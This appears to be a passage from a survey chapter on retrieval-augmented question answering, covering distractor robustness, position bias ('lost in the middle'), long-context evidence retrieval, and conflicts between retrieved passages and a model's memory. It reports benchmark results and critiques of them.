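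Cao and colleagues estimated how much accuracy readers lost to the remaining instability by keeping each reader's best answer to each question across different document orders and numbers of documents, up to a given limit. This raised accuracy by 8 points for GPT-5 and 15 points for Qwen3-4B, bringing the small model close to GPT-5. No real system could gain this much just by ignoring distractors, because choosing the best of many attempts also counts lucky guesses. Still, the larger gain for Qwen3-4B suggests that the weaker reader could often produce the right answer but did not do so consistently.

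### Does training against distractors still pay?

Including distractors in training is another way to make a reader more robust. Ding, Tao and colleagues (2025) asked in *Revisiting Robust RAG* whether elaborate versions of this training still help stronger models. They trained each model on questions paired with passages, then tested it with the top five search results.

The simplest method used a random passage from the search results for training. Others used a passage containing the answer, the top-ranked passage, or a mixture of high-ranked, low-ranked and random passages. Ding and colleagues also tried invariant risk minimization, which penalizes a model if its error differs between kinds of passages.

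For Llama 2 7B (2023), the best method beat random choice by 5.7 points of exact match, averaged over four tests. About half of that advantage came from WebQuestions, which had only 278 test questions. For Llama 3 8B (2024), the advantage was only 0.8 points. In the Qwen family, it was 0.6 points for both the older Qwen1.5 7B and the newer Qwen2.5 7B, so the elaborate methods were barely better than random choice even for the older model.

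The next table shows exact-match scores for Qwen2.5 readers of different sizes, with passages chosen at random or by the best of the four methods.

| Parameters | Natural Questions, random | Natural Questions, best | Difference | HotpotQA, random | HotpotQA, best | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 16.3% | 19.3% | 3.1 | 18.1% | 19.1% | 1.0 |
| 1.5 billion | 24.6% | 25.6% | 1.0 | 23.5% | 24.1% | 0.6 |
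| 3 billion | 29.3% | 30.1% | 0.7 | 26.3% | 26.3% | 0.0 |
| 7 billion | 34.1% | 34.7% | 0.6 | 30.3% | 30.5% | 0.2 |
| 32 billion | 36.1% | 36.1% | 0.0 | 33.8% | 34.5% | 0.7 |
| 72 billion | 40.0% | 40.0% | 0.0 | 36.8% | 37.5% | 0.8 |

On Natural Questions, the benefit of selecting passages carefully disappears by the time the reader model reaches 32 billion parameters. On HotpotQA, it disappears at 3 billion but returns at larger sizes. Llama 3 70B, which scored highest on both tests, still gained 2.3 points from careful selection on Natural Questions. The benefit is small for most strong readers, but it does not shrink steadily as readers get stronger.

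Simple training with randomly chosen passages still raised the average score of Llama 3 8B from 34.8% to 48.3%. As with the small readers, some of this improvement probably came from learning the expected answer format. The "random" passages came from the search results for the same question, so they were often related to it and gave the model practice with realistic distractors.

Training on especially hard distractors can help further. Amiraz and colleagues trained two Llama models on 800 questions with the most distracting passages they could find or generate. They compared this with no training and with training on ordinary search results, with or without reranking. On average over four tests, training on the hard distractors beat the best of these alternatives by 4.9 points for the 3-billion-parameter model and 1.7 points for the 8-billion-parameter one.

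Most of the improvement came on questions whose passages lacked the answer. On such questions from TriviaQA, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 39.8% before training, at most 58.4% after training on ordinary results, and 68.9% after training on hard distractors. When the passages contained the answer, this model sometimes scored a few points lower after training on hard distractors than after training on ordinary results.

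### Reasoning models and hard distractors

A reader that reasons can check each passage before it answers. In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) tested seven reasoning models from 2025 on 11 datasets, three of which (SealQA, MultihopRAG and MuSiQue) require retrieved text. The table gives simple averages over those three. The random condition added 100 unrelated documents to each question. The hard distractors came with the original tests.

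| Reader | No distractors | Random documents | Hard distractors | Points lost to hard distractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79.0% | 77.0% | 44.8% | 34.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 74.5% | 68.3% | 45.2% | 29.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 74.1% | 67.1% | 58.1% | 16.0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 70.1% | 53.7% | 57.3% | 12.8 |
| Qwen3 4B | 66.2% | 58.4% | 25.6% | 40.6 |
| Qwen3 30B | 64.8% | 58.1% | 30.6% | 34.2 |
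| R1-Distill-Llama 8B | 56.3% | 49.4% | 18.4% | 37.9 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro was the strongest reader without distractors and lost only 2 points with random documents, but with hard distractors it scored below gpt-oss-120b and DeepSeek R1. The two smallest readers lost the most. Stronger readers therefore seem to resist distractors better, but a reader's accuracy without distractors is a poor predictor of its accuracy with hard ones.

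Lee and colleagues' exact figures warrant caution. They report 28% in one place and 61% in another for what appears to be the same Qwen3 30B model on MultihopRAG with hard distractors. Their headline drop of up to 80% comes from the 8-billion-parameter model and an average that heavily weights the lowest scores. With an ordinary average over the 11 datasets, that model's score falls by 45%.

Lee and colleagues also trained three of the models with reinforcement learning that rewarded them for quoting the helpful part of the input as well as for answering correctly. With hard distractors, this raised the average score on the three retrieval tests by 14.3 points for R1-Distill-Llama 8B, 3.2 for Qwen3 4B and 4.9 for Qwen3 30B. Special training can therefore still help a fairly capable reader if it rewards using the passages properly.

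### When longer reasoning makes distraction worse

Gema and colleagues built tests in which more reasoning lowers accuracy. A typical question is how many fruits you have if you have an apple and an orange, with up to five irrelevant statements about probabilities added to the prompt. The answer is always two. In one setup they asked for different amounts of reasoning, and in the other they specified no amount and compared the model's shorter and longer attempts at the same question.

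Claude Opus 4 was almost perfect with little reasoning, but its accuracy fell to around 85–90% as its reasoning grew longer. It often reached the simple answer and then returned to the irrelevant numbers. OpenAI's o3 was more consistent, perhaps partly because its reasoning was shorter. With five distractors, DeepSeek R1 scored 70% on its shortest attempts and 30% on its longest.

DeepSeek R1's drop in accuracy does not prove that longer reasoning caused the errors, since a model may reason for longer on questions it would get wrong anyway. When Gema and colleagues set the amount of reasoning themselves, R1 did not show the same drop. Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell in both setups, which is better evidence that the extra reasoning lowered accuracy.

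Lee and colleagues found a similar pattern on their broader set of tests. The more closely a distractor resembled the question, the longer the models reasoned and the less accurate they were. This too is only a correlation. Giving the models tools such as a retriever and a calculator raised scores on clean inputs but lowered them when distractors were present. Lee and colleagues suggest that an early mistake caused by a distractor can carry over into later steps.

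With ordinary search results, however, some reasoning helps. When Cao and colleagues switched reasoning off or reduced it to the minimum, the Qwen and GPT models became markedly less accurate and less robust, even on Natural Questions and MS MARCO, where one passage is usually enough. A reader given up to 100 documents has to work out which of them answer the question. The counting questions, by contrast, need almost no reasoning, so more of it mainly creates opportunities for error.

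## Evidence in the middle of a long input

When a reader is given many passages, its answer may also depend on where the useful one appears in the list. Liu, Lin and colleagues tested this in *Lost in the Middle* (2023) by giving readers the same passages in different orders. Their result is still a common reason for putting the best passages at the start or end of a prompt.

### Moving one passage through the list

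Liu and colleagues took 2,655 questions from Natural Questions, each with a Wikipedia paragraph that contains the answer. They mixed this paragraph with 9, 19 or 29 distractors, the passages that Contriever ranked highest among those without an accepted answer. Then they varied the answer paragraph's position in the list. An output counted as correct if it contained an accepted answer. Inputs with 30 passages were about 4,400 tokens long, which is short by today's standards.

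The table shows accuracy with 20 passages, next to the scores with no passage and with the correct passage alone.

| Reader | No passage | Correct passage alone | 1st of 20 | 5th | 10th | 15th | 20th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 56.1% | 88.3% | 75.8% | 57.2% | 53.8% | 55.4% | 63.2% |
| Claude 1.3 | 48.3% | 76.1% | 59.9% | 55.9% | 56.8% | 57.2% | 60.1% |
| LongChat-13B | 35.0% | 83.4% | 68.6% | 57.4% | 55.3% | 52.5% | 55.0% |
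| MPT-30B-Instruct | 31.5% | 81.9% | 53.7% | 51.8% | 52.2% | 52.7% | 56.3% |

Accuracy is high when the evidence is at the start or end of the input and low when it is in the middle, forming a U-shaped curve. GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy fell 22 points from the first position to the tenth, but the curve was shallow for Claude 1.3 and MPT, whose accuracy varied by less than 5 points. Liu and colleagues tested GPT-4 on 500 of the questions and found that it was more accurate than the other models but had the same kind of curve.

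GPT-3.5-Turbo did worse when the passage containing the answer was in the middle of the list than when it answered from memory, with no passages (closed-book). With 20 passages, it fell below its closed-book score when the answer was at the tenth or fifteenth position. With 30 passages, the version with a longer input limit fell below its closed-book score of 56.0% at all five middle positions tested, with a low of 50.5%. The retrieval gain at these positions was therefore negative, even though the input always contained the answer. The other three readers always scored above their closed-book scores, partly because those scores were lower.

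Adding distractors lowered the accuracy of Claude 1.3 and MPT far more than changing the position of the correct passage did. Claude's score fell 16 points, from 76.1% with the correct passage alone to 60.1% with 19 distractors and the passage in its best position. Moving the passage to its worst position lowered the score by another 4 points.

Readers might have learned that search results come in order of relevance, and so relied less on later ones. To test this, Liu and colleagues shuffled the distractors and stated in the prompt that the order was random. Accuracy fell slightly at the first position and rose slightly in the middle and at the end, but the U-shaped pattern remained. It also remained when they used random Wikipedia passages as distractors, although every reader scored higher.

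### Is the curve a weakness of small readers?

Only the larger Llama-2 models showed the U-shaped pattern. Liu and colleagues gave 20 passages to versions with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. The 7B model did best with the correct passage at the end and showed little or no advantage with it at the start. The 13B and 70B models did better with it at either end than in the middle. This could explain why earlier studies, which used models with fewer than 1 billion parameters, had found only a bias toward the most recent text.

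The small and larger Llama-2 models both showed position effects, but in different forms. Post-training cut the gap between the best and worst positions from 20 points to 10 for the 13B model but made little difference for the 70B model.

The effect is much smaller in newer readers, and it shrinks as they get larger. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) repeats the experiment with 20 passages and 500 questions in each of four languages. The table shows the difference in points between each reader's best and worst positions, without extended reasoning.

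| Reader | English | Average over English, Chinese, Arabic and Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 6.8 | 8.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | 3.5 | 4.1 |
| Qwen3 32B | 2.8 | 3.3 |
| Qwen3 235B | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4 (1.6 trillion) | 2.7 | 4.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.1 | 2.2 |

Most of the improvement comes between 1.7 and 8 billion parameters. Above that size, the differences are too small to rank the readers, since the best and worst of five scores on 500 questions will differ by a point or two by chance alone. Although the gaps are small, Li and colleagues report a distinct U shape for most of the readers.

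Extended reasoning flattened the curves of DeepSeek-V3.2 and DeepSeek-V4 further. Li and colleagues examined 65 questions on which DeepSeek-V3.2 did better with reasoning. In about two thirds, the version without reasoning had failed to reconcile conflicting passages or overlooked the most relevant one.

This test was easier than the original in one respect, because the distractors were random passages, which usually do less harm than related ones. *UNREAL* (2026) also found that random passages did less harm on another long-input test, and the difference grew with the number of distractors. However, Cao and colleagues used real search results and also found that the order of the passages had limited impact on recent models.

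### Proposed causes

Researchers have proposed three main explanations, which may all be partly right.

The first is that attention favors the two ends of the input. *Position Bias Correction is Insufficient for One-Pass Attention Sorting* (2026) summarizes findings from several groups that models give high attention weights to text at the beginning and end whether or not it is relevant. The very first tokens often act as "attention sinks", which absorb a large share of the weight even when they mean nothing, leaving less for passages in the middle.

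Reading direction may contribute to the lower accuracy when evidence is in the middle. Most current language models process each token using only the text before it, so they read the passages before they reach a question at the end of the prompt. Liu and colleagues compared such models with Flan-UL2, whose encoder reads the whole input in both directions. Flan-UL2's accuracy varied by only 1.9 points with the position of the evidence when the input was no longer than those used in its training. On longer inputs, it was also less accurate when the evidence was in the middle. Repeating the question before the passages did not help the one-directional models much, so reading direction is not the whole explanation.

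Position encoding, the way a model represents the order of its tokens, is another candidate. Many models use rotary encoding (RoPE), which makes the attention score between two tokens depend on the distance between them. *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) introduces a method that adjusts this encoding according to the question. On NoLiMa, a test of finding evidence in long texts, the method raised Qwen2.5-7B's average score from 28.5% to 46.1%, and Qwen3-4B's from 16.1% to 25.1%.

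That shows position encoding affects how well a model finds evidence, but not that it causes the U-shaped accuracy curve. The adjustment depends on the question, so it may simply direct more attention to relevant text wherever it is. The 2023 results also suggest that no single encoding is responsible, since LongChat used a rotary encoding and MPT used a different method, and both were sensitive to position.

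The third explanation is training data. In *Lost in the Middle: An Emergent Property from Information Retrieval Demands in LLMs*, Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025) trained models on tasks that required different kinds of recall. Training on tasks that required recall from anywhere in a long input produced a preference for the start, training on tasks that mostly required recent items produced a preference for the end, and training on both produced the U-shaped pattern. This is the most direct evidence for any of the causes, because the experimenters created the effect instead of observing it. They also found that attention sinks strengthened the preference for the start, so training data and attention both contribute.

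If training creates the effect, other training should reduce it. *Make Your LLM Fully Utilize the Context* (2024) describes training Mistral-7B on generated questions whose answers lay in segments of about 128 tokens within inputs of 4,000 to 32,000 tokens. Some questions required two or more segments. The trained model lost much less information from the middle. But instruction tuning is unlikely to be the original source of the problem, because Liu and colleagues found the U-shaped pattern in MPT-30B before instruction tuning and a weaker one after it.

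### Finding a literal match

Strong models can now find a plainly stated fact almost anywhere in inputs of at least 512,000 tokens. In 2023 this was difficult for some models even in short inputs. Liu and colleagues gave models a list of paired random codes and asked for the partner of one code. Claude 1.3 was almost perfect, but with 300 pairs the long-input version of GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 45.6% when the requested pair was at the worst position in the list. It scored 100% when the requested code was given both before and after the list.

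The usual test today is the "needle in a haystack", in which an experimenter hides one sentence in a long irrelevant text and asks the model about it. According to the *Sabiá-4 Technical Report* (2026), most current models score above 98%. In *Retrieval Quality at Context Limit*, McKinnon (2025) planted 26 facts in an input close to Gemini 2.5 Flash's context limit, and the model retrieved all of them regardless of position. *LEAPS* (2026) tested commercial models at 512,000 tokens on several such tasks, including one with paired codes, and most scores were near the maximum.

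### Finding evidence that requires an inference

Evidence is easy to find when the question repeats its words. *NoLiMa* (Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues, 2025) removes this overlap. In one example, the hidden sentence mentions that Stuart has been vegan for years, and the question is which character cannot eat brandade. Answering correctly requires knowing that brandade contains fish. GPT-4o, a leading model of 2024, scored 99.3% on short inputs and 69.7% at 32,000 tokens, where most of the other models lost more than half of their short-input score.

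Small reader models still do badly. In the position-encoding study, which asked about invented characters, the unmodified Qwen2.5-7B fell from 36.7% at 4,000 tokens to 17.2% at 32,000, and Qwen3-4B fell from 30.6% to 4.0%. The same models scored 77.0% and 75.4% on an ordinary question-answering task at 32,000 tokens, so input length alone does not explain the low scores. However, the models may have answered some of the ordinary questions from memory, which they could not do for invented characters.

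*The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* extends NoLiMa to newer readers and to inputs of up to a million characters (roughly 200,000 tokens). The questions need either one inference, such as who cannot eat fish-based meals, or two, such as who cannot eat brandade, a salt cod dish. Each score in the table is an average over five input lengths, using prompts that asked only for an answer.

| Reader | One inference, 10,000–50,000 characters | One inference, 300,000–700,000 | Two inferences, 10,000–50,000 | Two inferences, 300,000–700,000 |
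|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 98% |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 96% | 100% | 91% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 100% | 73% | 75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 96% | 79% | 40% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96% | 73% | 95% | 50% |
| Nemotron-3.5-Lightning 30B | 63% | 29% | 26% | 3% |

GPT-5 can find evidence that requires an inference in inputs of around 100,000 tokens, and it scored 94% on two-inference questions at a million characters. This is not yet true of strong models in general. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was nearly perfect on short inputs but lost almost half of its two-inference score on long ones. These figures are rough because each average covers 80 cases built from only four hidden sentences.

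Prompting for brief reasoning instead of citations raised scores on two-inference questions by an average of 27 points. Every reader improved, GPT-5 by 6 points and GPT-OSS-120B by 69. Some of this gain may come from dropping the citation format, since adding reasoning while keeping the citations raised scores by only 12 points on average.

### Combining scattered facts

The best models can combine two plainly stated facts, wherever they appear, in inputs of up to a million characters. In one test, *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* places two linked facts, such as who founded a company and what that person specializes in, at random among thousands of unrelated sentences. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash scored at least 98% at every length. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored between 93% and 100% on inputs of up to 700,000 characters.

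Readers differ more on harder texts. In another version of the test, the text stated both the NoLiMa clue and the fact needed to interpret it, and readers had to cite both lines. GPT-5 cited the clue in 95% of cases and the second fact in 99%. The figures were 65% and 21% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 12% and 7% for Nemotron. Failing to cite the second fact does not always mean that the reader overlooked it, because the fact was common knowledge that the reader could supply from memory.

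Scores were lower with real news articles. Each of the 50 questions required two to four facts. The readers received all the articles containing those facts plus 20 others, about 240,000 characters in total. GPT-5 answered 86% correctly, Claude Sonnet 4.5 82% and Gemini 3 Flash 78%. With ordinary retrieval of ten chunks, they scored 60%, 48% and 44%, because the retriever found all the necessary facts for only 19% of the questions. When an answer depends on several documents, a strong reader can therefore do much better with a long input that contains them all than with a short list that leaves some out.

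In MRCR, a test that many developers use, a long conversation contains two, four or eight similar requests, and the model must reproduce the response to one of them (*TrajLong*, 2026). To do this, it must tell the requests apart and keep track of their order. *LEAPS* found that commercial models still differed on the four-request version at 512,000 tokens. In *LongForge* (2026), even after training on the best of eight datasets, Qwen3.5-4B scored 32% with two requests, 21% with four and 15% with eight on inputs in the 256,000-token group.

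Training can make up for a large difference in size here. In *ACC* (2026), training a model on records of work by AI agents raised its MRCR score from 50% to 68%. That is about the same score as Qwen3-235B, which uses nearly eight times as many parameters for each token.

None of these experiments tested the strongest models of late 2026, which may well do better on inference and on scattered facts. GPT-5 already scored close to the maximum on the simpler tests of both.

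### What reordering passages gains

The standard remedy for position effects is to put the most relevant passages where the model uses them best. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends placing them at both ends of the input, and warns that accuracy drops by 15–20% when the right document is in the middle of 20 documents. In Liu and colleagues' results, only GPT-3.5-Turbo and, roughly, LongChat had a drop of that size, while Claude 1.3 lost at most 4 points.

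By Liu and colleagues' figures, always moving the correct passage from a random one of the five tested positions to the best one would have added 15 points for GPT-3.5-Turbo, 11 for LongChat, 3 for MPT and only 2 for Claude 1.3. The benefit in 2023 therefore did not depend in any simple way on how strong the reader was. Among the readers of 2026, the weakest gain most, but even moving the passage from the worst position to the best would add only 7 points in English for Qwen3 1.7B and 2 for GPT-5.2.

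The best position also differs between reader models. GPT-3.5-Turbo did best with the correct passage first, while MPT and the smallest Llama-2 did best with it last. Moving the best passage to the front can therefore worsen a small model's answers.

Gains from reordering should be smaller still in practice, because a retriever may rank a convincing distractor first, and reordering then puts that distractor in the favored position. *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment by Cuconasu and colleagues, which found that position had only a marginal effect in practical retrieval because it affects distracting passages as much as useful ones.

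Shortening the list of passages can help more than reordering it. Even with the correct passage in the best of 20 positions, GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 12 points lower than it did with that passage alone, and MPT scored 26 points lower. A reranker that keeps only the top three to five passages, as the *Hitchhiker's Guide* advises, could recover part of that loss, provided it does not discard the passage with the answer. That risk is much greater for questions that need several documents.

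## When a passage contradicts what the model knows

A model that uses retrieved passages well can also repeat their mistakes. In 2024, Google's AI search summaries told people to put glue on their pizza. *ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) suggests that the search had found a satirical or mistaken page. The model probably wouldn't have given this advice without that page. In WiTQA too, retrieved text sometimes led models to answer wrongly when they had recalled the correct answer without it.

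### Three kinds of conflict

A knowledge conflict occurs when two sources give incompatible answers to the same question. *Memory vs. Context* (2026) distinguishes conflicts between a passage and the model's parametric knowledge from conflicts between two passages.

An old fact can conflict with a new one in either setting, because the outdated value may be in the model's weights or in one of the passages. Both values may have been true when they were written, so their dates are the best evidence of which is current. This differs from a disagreement over who directed a film, where one source is wrong.

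### Faithful answers and correct answers

An answer is faithful if it agrees with the passage and correct if it agrees with the facts. The following table shows when an answer can be one without the other.

| | The reader's memory is right | The reader's memory is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The passage is right | Both sources give the correct answer | Following the passage gives the correct answer |
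| The passage is wrong | Following the passage gives a false answer | Neither source gives the correct answer |

A reader that always follows the passage is faithful in all four cases but correct only in the top row, where the passage is correct. A test that rewards faithfulness can therefore rank readers in the opposite order from one that rewards correctness. A reader's answers in the top right cell determine its utilization rate *u* for correct passages, and its answers in the bottom left cell determine its harm rate *h* for false ones.

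Whether a model should follow a passage that contradicts what it knows depends on the task. Someone who asks what a contract says wants an answer faithful to the contract, however odd its terms, but someone who asks for the maximum dose of a drug wants the correct dose, even if the passage is wrong. *Task Matters* (2025) makes this point about tasks in general, and adds that models rely more on a passage that explains its claims, which makes their answers worse when the task calls for their own knowledge.

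### Weighing the two sources

A reader that aims to be correct should consider how reliable each source is. Pham Van and Tran (2026), in *Don't Pick a Winner*, express this with Bayes' rule. When the passage and the reader's memory disagree,

odds that the passage is right = prior odds × *P*(*E* | passage right) / *P*(*E* | memory right)

The prior odds compare how often the passage and the memory are right in such conflicts. *E* is any further evidence about the particular case.

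Suppose the passage is right in nine conflicts out of ten and the memory in the tenth, so the prior odds are 9 to 1. The reader answers the question several times without the passage and gives the same answer every time. Suppose it is this consistent in 80% of the conflicts where its memory is right, but in only 5% of those where the passage is right. The odds become

9 × 0.05 / 0.80 ≈ 0.56

so the passage has a 36% chance of being right, and the reader should keep its own answer. If its answers had varied, the odds would have been 9 × 0.95 / 0.20 ≈ 43, and it should have followed the passage.

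The collection of documents matters too. If its passages were right in 99 conflicts out of 100, the odds would be about 6 to 1 in favor of the passage over the consistent memory. No fixed rule about which source to trust can suit both collections.

Pham Van and Tran tested this by giving language models the same questions with correct or false facts from Wikidata. They scored each method by its right answers minus wrong answers per 100 questions. With Qwen3.5-35B, the methods that followed the supplied facts or let the model choose scored 64 to 72 when the facts were correct and −57 to −74 when they were false. Two methods that started from the model's memory lost only 8 and 2 points with false facts, but they scored 40 and 1 with correct ones.

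### Swapping the name in a passage

In *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) replaced the answer in a passage with another name of the same type. In one altered passage, the United States declares war on Taiwan in 1917 instead of on Germany. When asked whom the US fought in the First World War, the model still answered Germany.

They used only questions that the reader had answered correctly from the original passage, and measured the memorization ratio

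*M* = *o* / (*o* + *s*)

where *o* is the share of answers that give the original name and *s* the share that give the substitute.

Longpre and colleagues used T5 models with 60 million to 11 billion parameters as readers, after training them on Natural Questions. On questions the models had seen in training, the ratio rose from under 15% for the smallest model to at least 50% for the largest. It rose as much on new questions whose answers had appeared in training.

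Much of what these readers had memorized came from that same training, so the result is weaker evidence about general knowledge. In the main experiment, the ratio was 27.1% on new questions whose answers had appeared in training, but 1.5% on new questions whose answers had not.

How much the readers relied on passages also depended on their training. Those trained with poorly matched passages relied more on memory. Longpre and colleagues nearly eliminated reliance on memory by adding altered passages to the training set, which cut the 27.1% to 1.9%. Accuracy on unaltered questions with unfamiliar answers also rose, from 32.9% to 40.0%.

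### False passages that read well

Replacing one name with another in a passage often leaves text that makes little sense. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, give the example of a text that calls London the capital of the USA and mentions its Washington Monument. ChatGPT still answered Washington, D.C. In the Llama 2 and Vicuna families, the larger model gave the answer it had memorized more often than the smaller one did, perhaps because it was better at detecting such contradictions.

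Xie and colleagues first recorded each model's own answer to each question and the background it gave from memory. They then had ChatGPT write a coherent passage supporting a different answer. They dropped questions on which the model changed its answer when shown its own background, and passages that did not clearly support the intended answer. Finally, the model chose between its original answer, the other answer and "uncertain".

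The table shows how often readers kept their own answer on PopQA, excluding "uncertain" responses. Each column heading gives the number of passages that supported that answer.

| Reader | 0 of 2 | 1 of 3 | 1 of 2 | 2 of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 2.6% | 34.6% | 58.4% | 83.7% |
| Llama 2 70B | 3.0% | 21.6% | 58.4% | 72.9% |
| Vicuna 7B | 1.7% | 29.5% | 45.9% | 74.6% |
| Vicuna 33B | 4.6% | 49.5% | 51.7% | 87.7% |
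| ChatGPT | 3.7% | 30.0% | 43.0% | 86.2% |
| GPT-4 | 8.9% | 50.3% | 65.4% | 91.0% |

All six models nearly always gave up their own answer when every passage supported a different one. They did so much less often when even one passage supported their answer. GPT-4, for example, kept its answer half the time when one passage supported it and two contradicted it. Xie and colleagues call this confirmation bias.

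Model size had no consistent effect on how often a model kept its own answer when a passage contradicted it. The larger Vicuna did so more often than the smaller one, while the larger Llama 2 did so as often as the smaller one or less. GPT-4 had one clear advantage, which was that the order of the passages hardly affected it. Llama 2 7B, by contrast, kept its own answer 33% of the time when the passage supporting that answer came first and 83% when that passage came last.

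These figures do not show which reader was right more often. GPT-4 answered only 51% of PopQA questions correctly from memory, so many of the answers it kept when a passage contradicted them were wrong.

### ClashEval

Wu and colleagues designed ClashEval to measure correctness, and it includes cases where only the passage or only the model's memory is right. It has more than 1,200 questions on drug doses, Olympic records, recent news, and dates, names and places from Wikipedia. GPT-4o wrote each question from a source text that contains the answer.

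They then made several false versions of each text. For doses, records and news, they multiplied the correct number by each of ten factors between 0.1 and 10. They moved years by up to a century in either direction. They changed names and places slightly, significantly or comically, so that Bob Green became Rob Greene, Bilgorn Grevalle or Blob Lawnface.

The six readers date from 2024 or earlier. The table's second and third columns of figures cover cases where the reader answered correctly without the passage and the passage was false. The last column covers cases where the reader answered incorrectly without the passage and the passage was correct.

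| Reader | Accuracy without a passage | Took the false value | Kept its right answer | Kept its wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 46% | 31.3% | 58.5% | 4.2% |
| Claude Sonnet | 34% | 40.1% | 43.6% | 5.1% |
| GPT-4o | 47% | 60.8% | 32.7% | 4.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | 34% | 62.6% | 23.7% | 5.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 25% | 49.0% | 38.8% | 7.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 23% | 52.9% | 20.8% | 4.1% |

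The models were far more likely to accept a false value than to reject a correct one. In the remaining cases, they gave a third answer. Llama 3 did this 26% of the time when the passage was false.

The stronger model in each family did better. Claude Opus gave the passage's false value 9 percentage points less often than Claude Sonnet. GPT-4o gave it about as often as GPT-3.5 but kept its own correct answer 9 points more often, because it gave fewer answers that matched neither. The comparison may understate the advantage of the stronger models, since the questions that only they can answer correctly are likely to be ones they answer with less confidence.

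The difference between companies was larger. Claude Opus and GPT-4o had almost the same closed-book accuracy, and both followed correct passages in 90% of the cases where they needed them. But the harm rate with false passages was 41.5% for Opus and 67.3% for GPT-4o. This gap probably comes from training, since neither knowledge nor skill in using correct passages explains it.

Retrieval would make even GPT-4o more accurate as long as more than about 40% of the passages were correct. GPT-4o answered 47% of the questions correctly without passages and 94% overall with correct ones. With false passages it would score about 15%, because it kept 32.7% of the answers it had right without them. For Opus, the threshold is about 29%.

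### The size of the error and the reader's confidence

All the readers were less likely to follow a value in a passage the further it was from their own answer. For example, one question asks for the maximum daily dose of olanzapine, a psychiatric drug, for agitation. The correct answer is 30 mg, and GPT-4o answered 20 mg without a passage. It kept 20 mg when the passage gave 3, 12 or 300 mg, but accepted both the correct 30 mg and a false 45 mg.

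Names showed the same pattern. For the tennis player Sandy Gumulya, GPT-4o rejected the name "Sandy Bubbleyumya" but accepted "Sandra Gumulya". So small errors are the hardest to catch, and a small error in a drug dose can still be dangerous.

Wu and colleagues measured confidence as the average probability that a model gave to the tokens of its closed-book answer. These probabilities were available only for GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and Llama 3. The models were less likely to follow the passage when they were more confident, as they should be, but the effect was weak. For every 10 points of added confidence, the chance of following the passage fell by 1 to 4.5 points, depending on the subject.

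Wu and colleagues tested a simple way to choose between the model's answers with and without the passage. They ranked the model's confidence in each answer against its confidence in other answers of the same kind, and kept the answer with the higher rank. On an even mix of correct and false passages, this raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 61.5% to 75.4%, but it also raised the share of cases in which GPT-4o wrongly kept its own answer from 2.1% to 8.5%.

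Additional passages also helped GPT-4o. With four related passages alongside the false one, it took the false value in 38% of cases instead of 58%, while its use of correct passages fell only from 90% to 87%. Claude Opus gained less. It took the false value in 24% of cases instead of 29%, but its use of correct passages fell from 90% to 78%.

### Current readers and a single false claim

Language models from 2025 and 2026 still accept most false claims in passages unless something prompts them to use their own knowledge. Jeripity Venkata (*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, 2026) put one false sentence, such as a wrong director for a film, before each of 450 PopQA questions. In a second version, the model first answered the question and then received the false sentence, presented as a new source that disagreed with its answer. In a third version, with 100 questions, the prompt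 told the model to use its own knowledge because the document might contain errors.

The table shows how often each model gave the false answer.

| Reader | Accuracy without a passage | Well-known facts, sentence alone | Well-known facts, after its own answer | All facts, told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 62.0% | 98.7% | 71.0% | 6.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.0% | 98.7% | 71.7% | 7.6% |
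| Llama 4 Maverick | 49.1% | 72.0% | 53.8% | 50.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.2% | 97.3% | 94.5% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 39.6% | 94.0% | 43.4% | 70.8% |

GPT-5.5 knew the most but still accepted almost every false sentence. A single instruction cut that rate to 6%, so it had the knowledge to reject them. Claude and Gemini responded the same way, while Llama and DeepSeek often followed the document even when instructed not to. Accepting the text therefore appears to be a default that the strongest models can override when instructed to.

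The near-total acceptance probably overstates the problem in real systems. A bare sentence before a question can look like an assumption the user wants the model to make. The scoring searched each reply for the false name, so it may have counted replies that mentioned the name only to reject it as acceptance.

*Choosing a Side is not Enough* (Luo, Rath and colleagues, 2026) used fuller documents and harder facts. It tested five current models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5, on questions in health, economics and psychology that every model could reliably answer without documents. For each question, another model wrote an encyclopedia-style article supporting the most plausible wrong answer. After reading it, the five models chose that wrong answer in most cases, although GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 kept their own answers more often than the others.

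Only about a third of responses mentioned the conflict. Gemini and two open models mentioned it more often in their reasoning than in the explanation they gave the user. Readers that mentioned the conflict were much more likely to choose the right answer. Readers mentioned it least in psychology, where the articles misled them most often.

### Search results that disagree

Real search results seldom contain planted errors, but they often disagree. Pham Van and Tran cite a 2026 finding that 57% of web queries return contradictory paragraphs. In *DRAGged into Conflicts*, Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) collected 458 questions likely to produce disagreement and had experts label the search results for each. They found misinformation in only five cases. Most disagreements had other causes, which call for different kinds of answer.

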